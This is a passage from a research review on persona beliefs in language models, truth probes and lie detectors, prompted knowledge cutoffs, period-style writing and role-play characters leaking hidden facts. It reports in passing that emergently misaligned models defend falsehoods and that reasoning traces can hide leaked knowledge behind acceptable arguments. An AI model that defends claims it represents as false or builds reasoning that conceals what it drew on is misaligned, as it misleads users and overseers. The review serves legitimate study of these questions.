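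On Llama, some of the gap came from the setting rather than the particular person. At the earlier layer, the matching biographical facts produced a gap of +0.88, facts about other personas +0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts about +0.35. On Qwen, only the matching facts produced a positive gap. The paper's main text describes the controls as failing to reproduce the effect, which is accurate for Qwen but too strong for Llama.

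The researchers put the statements in the user's turn, so they applied the probe to sentences attributed to the user while the model was in character. They report that their results did not change significantly when they scored statements in the model's own turn instead.

### Standing by a claim

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly each model held to the false claims. They inserted a claim as if the model had just made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. Another language model judged the replies. These are the results for Llama:

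| Training | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model often withdrew a claim while staying in the role. When playing Darwin, for example, it first asserted that the aether carries light. When challenged, it replied that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The reply could reflect the model's own knowledge of physics, but it could also fit the role, because the persona's instructions described Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty.

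Modesty can't fully explain the results, because the same models defended 65% of the claims that were true then and now. They defended only 0.5% of era-false claims, so the persona partly affected which falsehoods they defended.

The probe's scores were also somewhat related to the models' behaviour. The persona-tuned models defended about 27% of era-believed statements whose probe score was one standard deviation above average, and about 7% of those one standard deviation below. Some statements may be more plausible than others, which could raise both their probe scores and how often the models defend them. The link weakened but did not disappear when the researchers used the change in each score during training instead of the score itself.

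The challenge test is a poor measure of belief for the misaligned models because it partly measured a general tendency not to back down. These models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary factual errors that the probe rated as barely more true. They still defended misaligned falsehoods more often than ordinary truths, 56% against 35% on Llama, so this tendency doesn't fully explain the results.

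Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning gets the model to adopt a character it can already play, while emergent misalignment more deeply changes what the model treats as true. This fits a wider account in which chat models select from personas learned during training.

### A direction for what the persona would accept

The researchers trained another probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. All of these statements are false, so a signal for present-day truth should be of little use. The probe was right 95.2% of the time. The cosine similarity between its direction and the truth probe's was −0.003, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. This is no further from zero than expected for two random directions.

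A truth probe might have found only what the persona would say, but then the truth and persona directions should have lined up. When the two are perpendicular, moving activations along one doesn't change the score on the other. A model with this arrangement could represent that Darwin accepts the aether without representing the aether as real.

The angle is only modest evidence that the network works this way, because almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The probe may also have learned a property of the statements rather than of the speaker. The aether is a famous discarded theory, while many of the era-false statements are inventions that nobody ever believed. A probe could distinguish a discarded theory from an invention without any information about Darwin.

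The sentence "The Sun orbits the Earth" could help to distinguish a signal for the speaker's view from a signal for discarded theories, because Aristotle would accept it and Darwin would reject it. Only a signal for the speaker's view should give the sentence different readings under the two personas.

Sturgeon and colleagues ran a more direct check for Open Character Training. They removed the direction for what the persona would accept from the activations and measured the protection gap again. On Llama, 61% of the gap remained, and on Qwen, 78%. The separation between the two kinds of statement along that direction therefore does not explain most of the shift that this training produced.

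### Eight probes and a Ptolemaic astronomer

A statement supplied by researchers might not be one that the model would make. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) therefore used answers that models had generated themselves. Their 15 personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician, a wizard from Harry Potter and a dogmatic follower of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. They asked the follower of Ptolemy whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year.

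They tested whether eight existing probes could recover a model's *default belief*, the position it takes consistently as an ordinary assistant when it has no incentive to lie. They ran the probes on factual answers from the assistant and false answers from the personas, and measured the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen factual answer above a randomly chosen false one. Random ranking would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false answer higher.

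Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But a probe could do this by recognising the prompt, since every false answer followed a persona prompt and every factual answer followed the assistant's. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built three tests in which the right answer lacks some property that usually accompanies truth:

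- In the likelihood test, earlier rounds of a game reward wrong answers, so another wrong answer becomes the most probable continuation.
- In the persona-belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- In the obedience test, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", while a wrong answer appears as "[11]".

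The table gives AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the existing probes and for a new one that the researchers designed.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Nora's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, outside any chat | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Plain facts, as the assistant's words | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
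| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe: plain facts, plus prompts that demand wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two of these probes fell below chance when both answers came after the persona prompt. The obedience test suggests that the probes may have been detecting obedience to the prompt, rather than a signal of truth that had moved with the persona. In that test, all five existing probes in the table scored a wrong answer in the brackets the prompt asked for higher than a right answer in the wrong brackets. Under the astronomer's prompt, the answer that puts the Earth at the centre is also the one that obeys the prompt.

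Nora's test separates her belief from her instructions, and on Llama all five probes still ranked 42 above 13 more often than not. But two Gemma probes rated Nora's wrong answer as truer almost every time. The one trained on plain facts presented as the assistant's words scored 0.000 on Gemma 3 27B, and the one trained on plain facts outside a chat scored 0.001 on Gemma 4 31B. The prompt also states that Nora rejects 42, so these probes may have picked up a conflict with the earlier text, as Schouten and colleagues observed, rather than Nora's belief.

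The new probe is the best evidence that a model retains information about the facts when its persona changes. The probe's training data included prompts such as "No matter the question, always answer with No", followed by both the right and the wrong answer, so it could not tell the two apart by whether an answer obeyed the prompt or how likely it was. When it had to distinguish right from wrong answers after the same persona prompt, it scored 0.98 on Llama, 0.90 on Gemma 3 and 0.99 on Gemma 4.

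von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe to find factual correctness, however, so its success shows only that a direction of this kind exists. The network could contain another direction that follows the speaker. Fictional personas were the hardest for the new probe. On Llama, its score was 0.89 for both the wizard and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation, compared with 1.00 for the conspiracy theorist. The researchers suggest that models learn so much text about these imaginary worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one.

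### Truth or plausibility

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe could also respond to how plausible a statement sounds or how well it fits its context. A sentence about the aether fits better in a conversation with Darwin than one about the Sun orbiting the Earth. That difference could produce a protection gap without any change in what the network represents as true. It would also explain why biographies of other historical people produced much of the gap on Llama, since such biographies make old-fashioned claims less surprising.

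The likelihood test is some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. A probe trained on plain facts, much like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, scored 0.98 on Llama even though the false answer was always more probable. On Gemma 4 it scored only 0.59. The test also used short yes-or-no answers, and the probability of "No" in a game is quite different from the plausibility of a whole sentence coming from a Victorian naturalist.

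The choice of layer also complicates these results. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text, then tested it on statements in chat format. At their preferred layer of Llama, it ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the earlier layer it did no better than chance. The comparison with other people's biographies comes from that earlier layer, so it is uncertain how much of the gap the change of setting alone can explain.

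### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation is enough like a belief to count as one. A representation can meet each criterion to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. But on the questions researchers can use, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to one set of test statements, and the accuracy of existing probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

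*Coherence* requires the representation to treat related statements consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats coherence as a matter of degree and distinguishes the strength of a single belief from its stability within a system of beliefs.

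Coherence can't identify whose beliefs a probe has found. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that what most Westerners believe can be as coherent as what is true. The same goes for Aristotle's astronomy, in which the Sun moves around a stationary Earth. Alice's opinion satisfied the CCS formula because it was coherent too.

*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail this requirement. *Use* requires the representation to guide what the model does.

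Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four with probes on whole layers and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked consistently across subjects. Results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts.

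These criteria are for beliefs about the world, so they need adjusting before they can identify a speaker's beliefs. A signal that perfectly matched Aristotle's beliefs would fail the accuracy test on astronomy, because it would be wrong whenever he was. Researchers would have to score the signal against what he believed, and then check that it changed when the text had a different speaker.

The criterion of use is the hardest for the role-play studies to meet. Sturgeon et al. and von Klinski et al. read models' activations while the models were in character, but did not change those activations to see how it affected what the character wrote. We therefore still don't know which part of the activations makes a model say that the Earth is at the centre of the universe when it writes as a Ptolemaic astronomer.

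## Predicting what a writer at an earlier date would know

Charles Darwin died in 1882, so he can't have known that Alfred Wegener would propose continental drift 30 years later. Dates give the cleanest test of whether a model's predictions stay within what an author could have known, because researchers can check the limit without any record of the author's beliefs. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, define this limit by assigning each fact f the time τ(f) when people could first have verified it. A writer at time t could have used f only if τ(f) ≤ t.

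A text's date limits what its writer could have known, but it doesn't show that the writer knew everything published by then. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1866, for example, but Darwin seems never to have read them.

Writing from an earlier date involves three separate tasks. Take a newspaper editor in early July 1914, a few days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand:

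- **Avoiding later facts.** The editor can't mention the Battle of the Somme.
- **Predicting with the uncertainty of the time.** The editor may fear a war between Austria and Serbia, but can't be sure that it will draw in most of Europe.
- **Reproducing the period's outlook and style.** The editor probably takes empires for granted, and writes as newspapers did in 1914.

A model imitating a writer from July 1914 could leave out every later event and still predict the fall of four empires with more confidence than anyone could have justified then. It could also match the style of an editor of the time but mention radar, which was developed later.

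### Facts that change with the year

Models are fairly good at recalling what was true in a stated year. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models on facts that held only for a limited period. On average, the models gave a fact the highest probability when the stated year was within that period, and lower probabilities the further the year was from it.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how a year in the prompt affects the fact a model recalls, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of their prompts is "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct completion is Real Madrid, or Juventus if the year is changed to 2020. They copied the activations at the end of the player's name from one version of the prompt into the other. This made the answer for the copied year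 more likely and the other answer less likely, while the probabilities of the player's other clubs hardly changed. The year had therefore altered how the model represented Ronaldo, and this affected the answer. The model also used the year more directly, through attention from the last word of the prompt. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found particular attention heads that are needed to recall facts that change over time but not facts that never change.

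But the year in these prompts is the year the sentence is about, not the year someone wrote it. Anyone who writes "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid" is looking back, so a model can complete the sentence correctly without estimating when its author lived.

### Telling a chat model to forget

Researchers have more often tested whether chat models follow a knowledge cutoff set in the prompt. TimeChara, a 2024 benchmark, set a similar cutoff in fiction by having models play characters who, at a given point in a story, could not yet know what happens later. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, used real dates and three chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested two versions of the cutoff instruction on three sets of questions.

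| Test set | Questions | Example, with its cutoff | Answer that respects the cutoff | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? (2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

On the factual and counterfactual sets, the model chose between two answers and succeeded if the instruction made it switch. On the semantic set, it succeeded if the instruction moved its definition closer to the old meaning. This standard is lenient, because a definition could move slightly and still describe the video app.

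The Olympics question is harder because the later knowledge is only indirectly relevant: the question does not mention the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021. The model has to infer that the date it learned depends on an event after 2018, then work out what people expected before that event. The question about the president only requires the model to select the right fact for the year, which is what Niwa and colleagues observed.

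Gao and colleagues suggest that models may fail because some of their training text has no date, and because their training as assistants may lack examples of cutoff instructions. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the counterfactual set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, so chat models can do better than the 19.2%.

Asking an ordinary chat model to reason step by step can have the opposite effect. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that it cut GPT-4o's success on counterfactual questions from 51% to 25%. They suspect that the reasoning leads the model to recall later events. With their own prompts, the model writes very little before answering. It either restates its cutoff in a sentence (*self-recall*) or briefly summarizes relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their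 years (*question-recall*).

Using self-recall and then question-recall raised the success rate on the counterfactual questions from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o, from 39% to 59% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 62% to 70% for gpt-oss-120b. These figures count only answers correct for the cutoff date. By Gao and colleagues' looser standard, GPT-4o scored 57% with the original prompt, compared with 14% in the earlier study. Asai and colleagues had kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, so the percentages seem to depend heavily on how researchers select the questions.

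Asai and colleagues also built a benchmark of 900 events from the thirteenth century onwards. They asked whether an event with a given name had ever occurred, and set the cutoff between zero and nine years before it. The combined prompts raised Llama's average success from 72% to 90%. With the original prompt, Llama did slightly better when the cutoff was further from the event. But the right answer was always "No", so a prompt that made the model more likely to say no would also raise the score. Including some cutoffs after the event, where the right answer is "Yes", would have ruled this out.

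### Training a model to check dates

Ding and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt affected how often models leaked knowledge from after the specified date. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same boundary. The same instruction also worked better before the question than after it. They conclude that prompts push a model towards a period without making it check whether each fact belongs to that period.

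Ding and colleagues therefore trained models to do the checking. A stronger model, such as GPT-5.4, read a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer, then wrote a critique that identified any claims from after the cutoff and gave a verdict on the answer. The team trained two versions of Qwen2.5 to write such critiques. When tested, these two models answered questions without writing a critique first.

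The table shows how often models gave the true outcome of an event when the cutoff fell 1, 14 or 30 days before it.

| Model | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
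| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | 81.4% | 65.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% |

Training on critiques reduced average leakage from 76.75% to 0.75% for the smaller Qwen model and from 69.8% to 5.8% for the larger one. Training on good answers instead reduced it only to 35.5% and 20.75%. In longer, encyclopedia-style texts, critique training reduced the share of post-cutoff claims from about 22% to 14% for the smaller model and from 23% to 12% for the larger one. The smaller model's share was still 22% when the critiques checked only whether claims were true, and not when they became known, so the training helped with longer texts because it taught the model about dates as well as accuracy.

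The short questions can't show whether the trained models predict as a person at the time would have. The measure counts every correct answer as a leak, even though someone asked about an election the day before will sometimes guess the winner. Ding and colleagues attribute the higher leakage one day before an event to models' weak sense of exact dates. Some of it could also come from legitimate forecasting, since more relevant information is available a day before an event than a month before. A model that never names the winner would show no leakage, but it wouldn't reproduce what people expected at the time.

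### Forecasting an outcome the model has already seen

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can reproduce the uncertainty that people had before an event. They gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, on events from 2023 to 2025. The models' training data ended between April 2024 and January 2025. About 200 of the questions were resolved before April 2024, so every model had probably seen the answers. The others were resolved after January 2025, so no model should have seen their answers. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

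If the instruction worked, a model would forecast equally well on both groups, provided that they were equally difficult. The researchers measured each forecast with the Brier score, in a version for yes-or-no questions that runs from 0 to 1,

B = (p − y)²,

where p is the probability that the model gave to "yes", and y is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. A model that always says 50% scores 0.25.

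One question was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the probability at 100%. Finland joined, so the score was (1 − 1)² = 0. Its reasoning included ratification by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which the instruction should have ruled out. A later question was whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025. The model estimated 67% from the usual rate of signings. No country signed, so it scored (0.67 − 0)² = 0.45.

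Most leaks are harder to identify in a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, and its reasoning included only how rare such ceasefires had been. A careful forecaster could have given the same answer without knowing the outcome. This kind of leak is detectable only from an average score that is too good for someone who didn't know the outcomes.

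The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups of questions. For example, a model that scored 0.11 on events it had seen and 0.24 on events it had not would, with the instruction, score about 0.17 on the events it had seen. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress because the model has learned it more thoroughly.

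Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning to the instruction made little further difference. The three models trained specifically to reason had larger remaining gaps than the other six (0.097 against 0.067), even though slightly more of their reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff (98.8% against 98.2%). Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to detect leaks. The researchers think training to reason may teach models to build acceptable arguments for answers they remember. With only three such models, the larger gap could also reflect better memory for past events.

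To answer the objection that the later questions were harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions about the last three months of 2024. These events fell within the training data of DeepSeek-V3.2 but came after GPT-5.1's data ended in September. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On events that neither model had seen, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was not the better forecaster in general.

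Human forecasters also found the two groups of questions about equally hard. Their predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out every difference in difficulty, but a difference that explained the models' results would have to affect models and not people.

### Period prose

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) studied outlook and style. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue them in the same style. They trained a small model to estimate when a text was published, because people are poor at dating short passages.

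They then compared the estimated dates of the continuations with those of real passages, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310, and its continuations most often looked as if they came from the twenty-first century. Giving it 20 example passages instead of one didn't help (0.350). GPT-1914, a much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. A version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages scored 0.002.

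Human review was a harder test than the dating model. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, which was part of Germany in 1914, and the disease beriberi, which many writers then blamed on a fungus. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again on questions and answers based on some of these passages and tested it on others. Expert readers judged 80% of its answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64% for GPT-4o and 48% for the ordinary GPT-4o-mini. When other experts tried to pick the authentic text from four passages, they chose correctly 56% of the time and picked the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time.

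As many as 20% of the answers from some models contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". These disclaimers respect the cutoff, but nobody in 1914 could have written them, because the writer would have to know what people had yet to discover.

The experts found it hard to judge whether a passage was plausible. Two of them agreed about 79% of the time, and they often had to look up what people knew in 1914. So dates make it easy to check for later facts, but not to check a writer's attitudes.

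### Models that have never read about the future

GPT-1914 is one of a growing number of models whose developers leave later text out of the training data to try to keep the model from learning about later events. The largest described here is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were under the model. The descriptions became more improbable for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the trend levelled off.

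The Ranke-4B models allow comparisons between periods. According to daily.dev's summary of the project page, researchers at the University of Zurich trained these 4-billion-parameter models from scratch, with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes similar models for recent history, with up to 4 billion parameters and a separate version for each month from 2013 to 2024. It reports that the larger models come closer to the performance of ordinary models.

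Later facts can still get into a model trained only on period text. Underwood and colleagues call such training the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, but talkie has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that old documents may carry the wrong date or contain a modern introduction or footnotes. Turning such a model into a chat assistant adds more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during this stage, and an earlier version answered in lists afterwards.

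A model's ignorance of later inventions can also be hard to tell apart from incompetence. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on texts from 1800 to 1875, then prompted it with words for later inventions. Given "computer", it described an enlarged and diseased lung. They propose that this came from Victorian associations between calculation, medical statistics and illness. But they didn't test this by examining the model's internals, and a small model can also produce irrelevant text simply because it isn't very capable.

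Two literary scholars also tried to separate ten of the model's passages from ten genuine ones. One recognised every generated passage, while the other took 40% of them for genuine. Between them, they misjudged 45% of the genuine passages, including extracts from Dickens and Trollope. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that experts' impressions are an unreliable measure of period style.

Even perfectly filtering a model's training data by date would not give it the knowledge of any one writer. Everything printed before 1875 includes the work of both Darwin and Mendel, so a model trained on it would still have to infer which parts of that knowledge a particular author had.

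### A dated document and a base model

The failures with cutoff instructions all come from chat models, so they don't establish what a base model does with a document from 1913. A cutoff instruction appears in a present-day conversation, where the model has to predict the reply of an assistant that has read about the First World War and is pretending it hasn't. People find it hard to set aside what they know (the curse of knowledge), so a reply that reveals later knowledge may be realistic. Someone writing a diary in 1913 had no knowledge of the war to suppress, and a base model has trained on many texts by such authors.

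Chat models have also had further training that rewards correct answers. If GPT-4o gives 2021 as the year of the Olympics, it may have accurately estimated what someone in 2018 would have expected but given the true year because of this training. In the experiment on period prose, GPT-4o's usual style as an assistant may likewise have hidden an ability that the underlying model had.

There are also reasons to expect leaks from a base model. A text dated 1913 may be a modern novel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the texts that begin like a 1913 diary are recent fiction. In any given sentence, a novelist hints at the coming war with probability 0.02, and a real diarist happens to write something similar with probability 0.0001. The best prediction gives such a hint a probability of

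0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0021,

and almost all of this comes from the novelists. If the model then generates a hint, the probability that the author is a novelist rises from 10% to about 96%, and the model should continue with a novelist's hindsight. The leak would then reflect a correct inference about the wrong kind of author.

The closest evidence on base models comes from verb tenses. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models openings such as "In 1960 there". If a model continues with "was", it treats 1960 as past. Across 13 base models, the past tense stopped being more likely than the present or future at a year that was, on average, within about ten months of the end of the training data. The researchers got almost the same answer by counting how often years and tenses occurred together in one model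 family's training text. The models could therefore have learned this from word associations, without inferring anything about a writer.

van Adrichem and colleagues then stated a different current year in the prompt. The year that the models gave when asked directly changed as intended in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses did so in only 1.7%. So a model can name the year it has been given and still write as if it were living in another. This counts against the idea that stating a date is enough to make a model adopt a writer's position in time. But a stated year gives far less evidence about the author than several pages of a real letter, with its spelling, prices and news.

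No published study appears to have tested directly whether a modern base model, given a dated document, predicts what its author could know, but the models needed for such a test already exist. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, with the same design and amount of computation. Researchers could give both models the start of a little-known newspaper article from 1930 that breaks off at "business should recover by". If the twin tracks what the writer knew, its predictions of the year should be about as uncertain as talkie's, but if it draws on later knowledge, it should favour the years in which the Depression eased.

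The two models would also differ because talkie learned from scanned pages full of transcription errors. Researchers would therefore also need to change the article's date and check whether the twin's predictions changed with it.

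## Keeping a speaker ignorant of facts the model can see

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a game character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The model that writes the character's lines receives the Spanish sentence and understands it. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse, which it should not know about.

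To avoid this, a model must recognise what the character doesn't know and also write within that limit. It may do only the first, correctly answering that the character speaks no Spanish but still revealing the mirror. Prompted cutoffs pose the same problem, except that the facts come from training rather than from the prompt.

### Recognising a boundary without keeping to it

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately. Six models played 40 real and fictional characters and answered questions about things outside the character's time or world. Some questions asked whether the character knew of the thing, and the right answer was always "No". Others asked for a fact about it, and the right choice was always to decline to answer.

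GPT-5.5 was right on 86.9% of the direct questions but declined to answer only 45.2% of the factual ones. In half of the matched pairs, it denied that the character knew of the thing but answered the factual question in a separate conversation. It got both questions wrong in only 4.5% of pairs. A tendency to answer "No" could inflate the score on the direct questions, so the size of the gap between the two scores is uncertain.

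*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) puts the hidden fact in the prompt. In one of its 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked each model whether Mary was likely to be aware of the mould and whether she would pay for the can or report the mould. They then told the model that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models tested. Guessing would score 50%.

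| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but in more than a third of the stories it predicted what someone who knew the fact would do. The scores for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable are harder to interpret, because a model might take "reasonable" to mean wise given all the facts. Also, the main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks.

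Gu and colleagues also added the awareness question and the model's own answer to the prompt before asking what the character would do. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. So the models could use the character's ignorance to predict behaviour once the prompt stated it, but often didn't otherwise.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less, raising GPT-4o's accuracy to 62.8%. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o's reasoning was that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because of the snake. It did not address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

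### The curse of knowledge in people

People make a similar mistake, though perhaps a much smaller one. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) gave adults a version of the moved-object story. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first.

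*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) summarises Birch and Bloom's results. Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container gave a 34% chance that Vicki would look there first, compared with 23% among those who knew only that Denise had moved it. Vicki's knowledge was the same either way, so the difference came from what the participants knew. When Denise moved the violin to a purple container, which stood somewhere else, knowing its location had no significant effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge interferes mainly when it suggests something the other person might plausibly do.

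Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt then ran seven larger experiments and found an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. In the largest experiment, the two estimates were 22% and 17%. They also questioned whether the effect measures egocentrism, because in one experiment estimates for the red container rose even when participants knew the violin was in the purple one.

The curse of knowledge also makes false-belief tasks harder to interpret. A child who says that Sally will look in the box may not understand false beliefs, or may understand them but be unable to set aside the marble's real location. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, call for new measures to help separate the mechanisms. When a language model fails such a task, the same two explanations are possible.

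### Scenes with a twin

Zhang tested whether models show a curse of knowledge when they speak freely in a role. In games and simulations, a program often keeps a record of who is present, what each character can hear and which languages each one knows. It passes this record to a model that writes one character's lines, so the model has information that the character lacks.

The study uses 480 scenes, each with a twin that changes only the hidden fact. In the twin of the Spanish scene, the mechanics might mention a glove in the basement instead of a mirror in the warehouse (the glove and basement are invented for this illustration). The character, the companion's question and everything else stay the same. For each reply, Zhang computed

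D = I(own fact) − I(twin's fact),

where I(own fact) is 1 if the reply names the object or place hidden in its own scene and 0 otherwise, and I(twin's fact) does the same for the object or place in the twin. *Net use* is the average of D in percentage points.

The subtraction cancels out lucky guesses. If the model has no information about the conversation and always has the character say "check the basement", D is −1 in the warehouse scene, where the basement is the twin's place, and +1 in the basement scene, for an average of 0. If the character instead mentions the warehouse in the warehouse scene and the basement in the basement scene, D is 1 both times and net use is 100 points.

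Zhang also ran versions in which the character could know the fact, for example because it spoke the language or had a working translator. A model that avoided leaks by never repeating anything would do badly on these versions. In separate prompts, the models translated the foreign sentences and answered whether the character could hear and understand them. These checks help distinguish a leak from a failure to understand the scene.

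### What the characters gave away

The main experiment used 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each with at most 40 billion parameters. Net use was 67 points when the scene listed the languages the character knew and the speech was in another language, and 72 points when the speech was in English but the scene marked it as inaudible to the character. Every model scored above 45 points on both. When meaningless noise replaced the speech, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden fact.

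Most of the models had recognised the boundary. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 correctly answered that the character could not understand it in at least 87% of scenes, while GLM-4.7-Flash always answered that the character understood. Among scenes where a model answered correctly, net use was 68 points, about the same as overall. For unheard speech, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misread the scene, so some of their leaks came from not recognising the boundary.

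Sometimes a single reply both kept the character ignorant and used information the character shouldn't have had. One character complained that it couldn't understand a word, then added, "Something about the parking lot, though."

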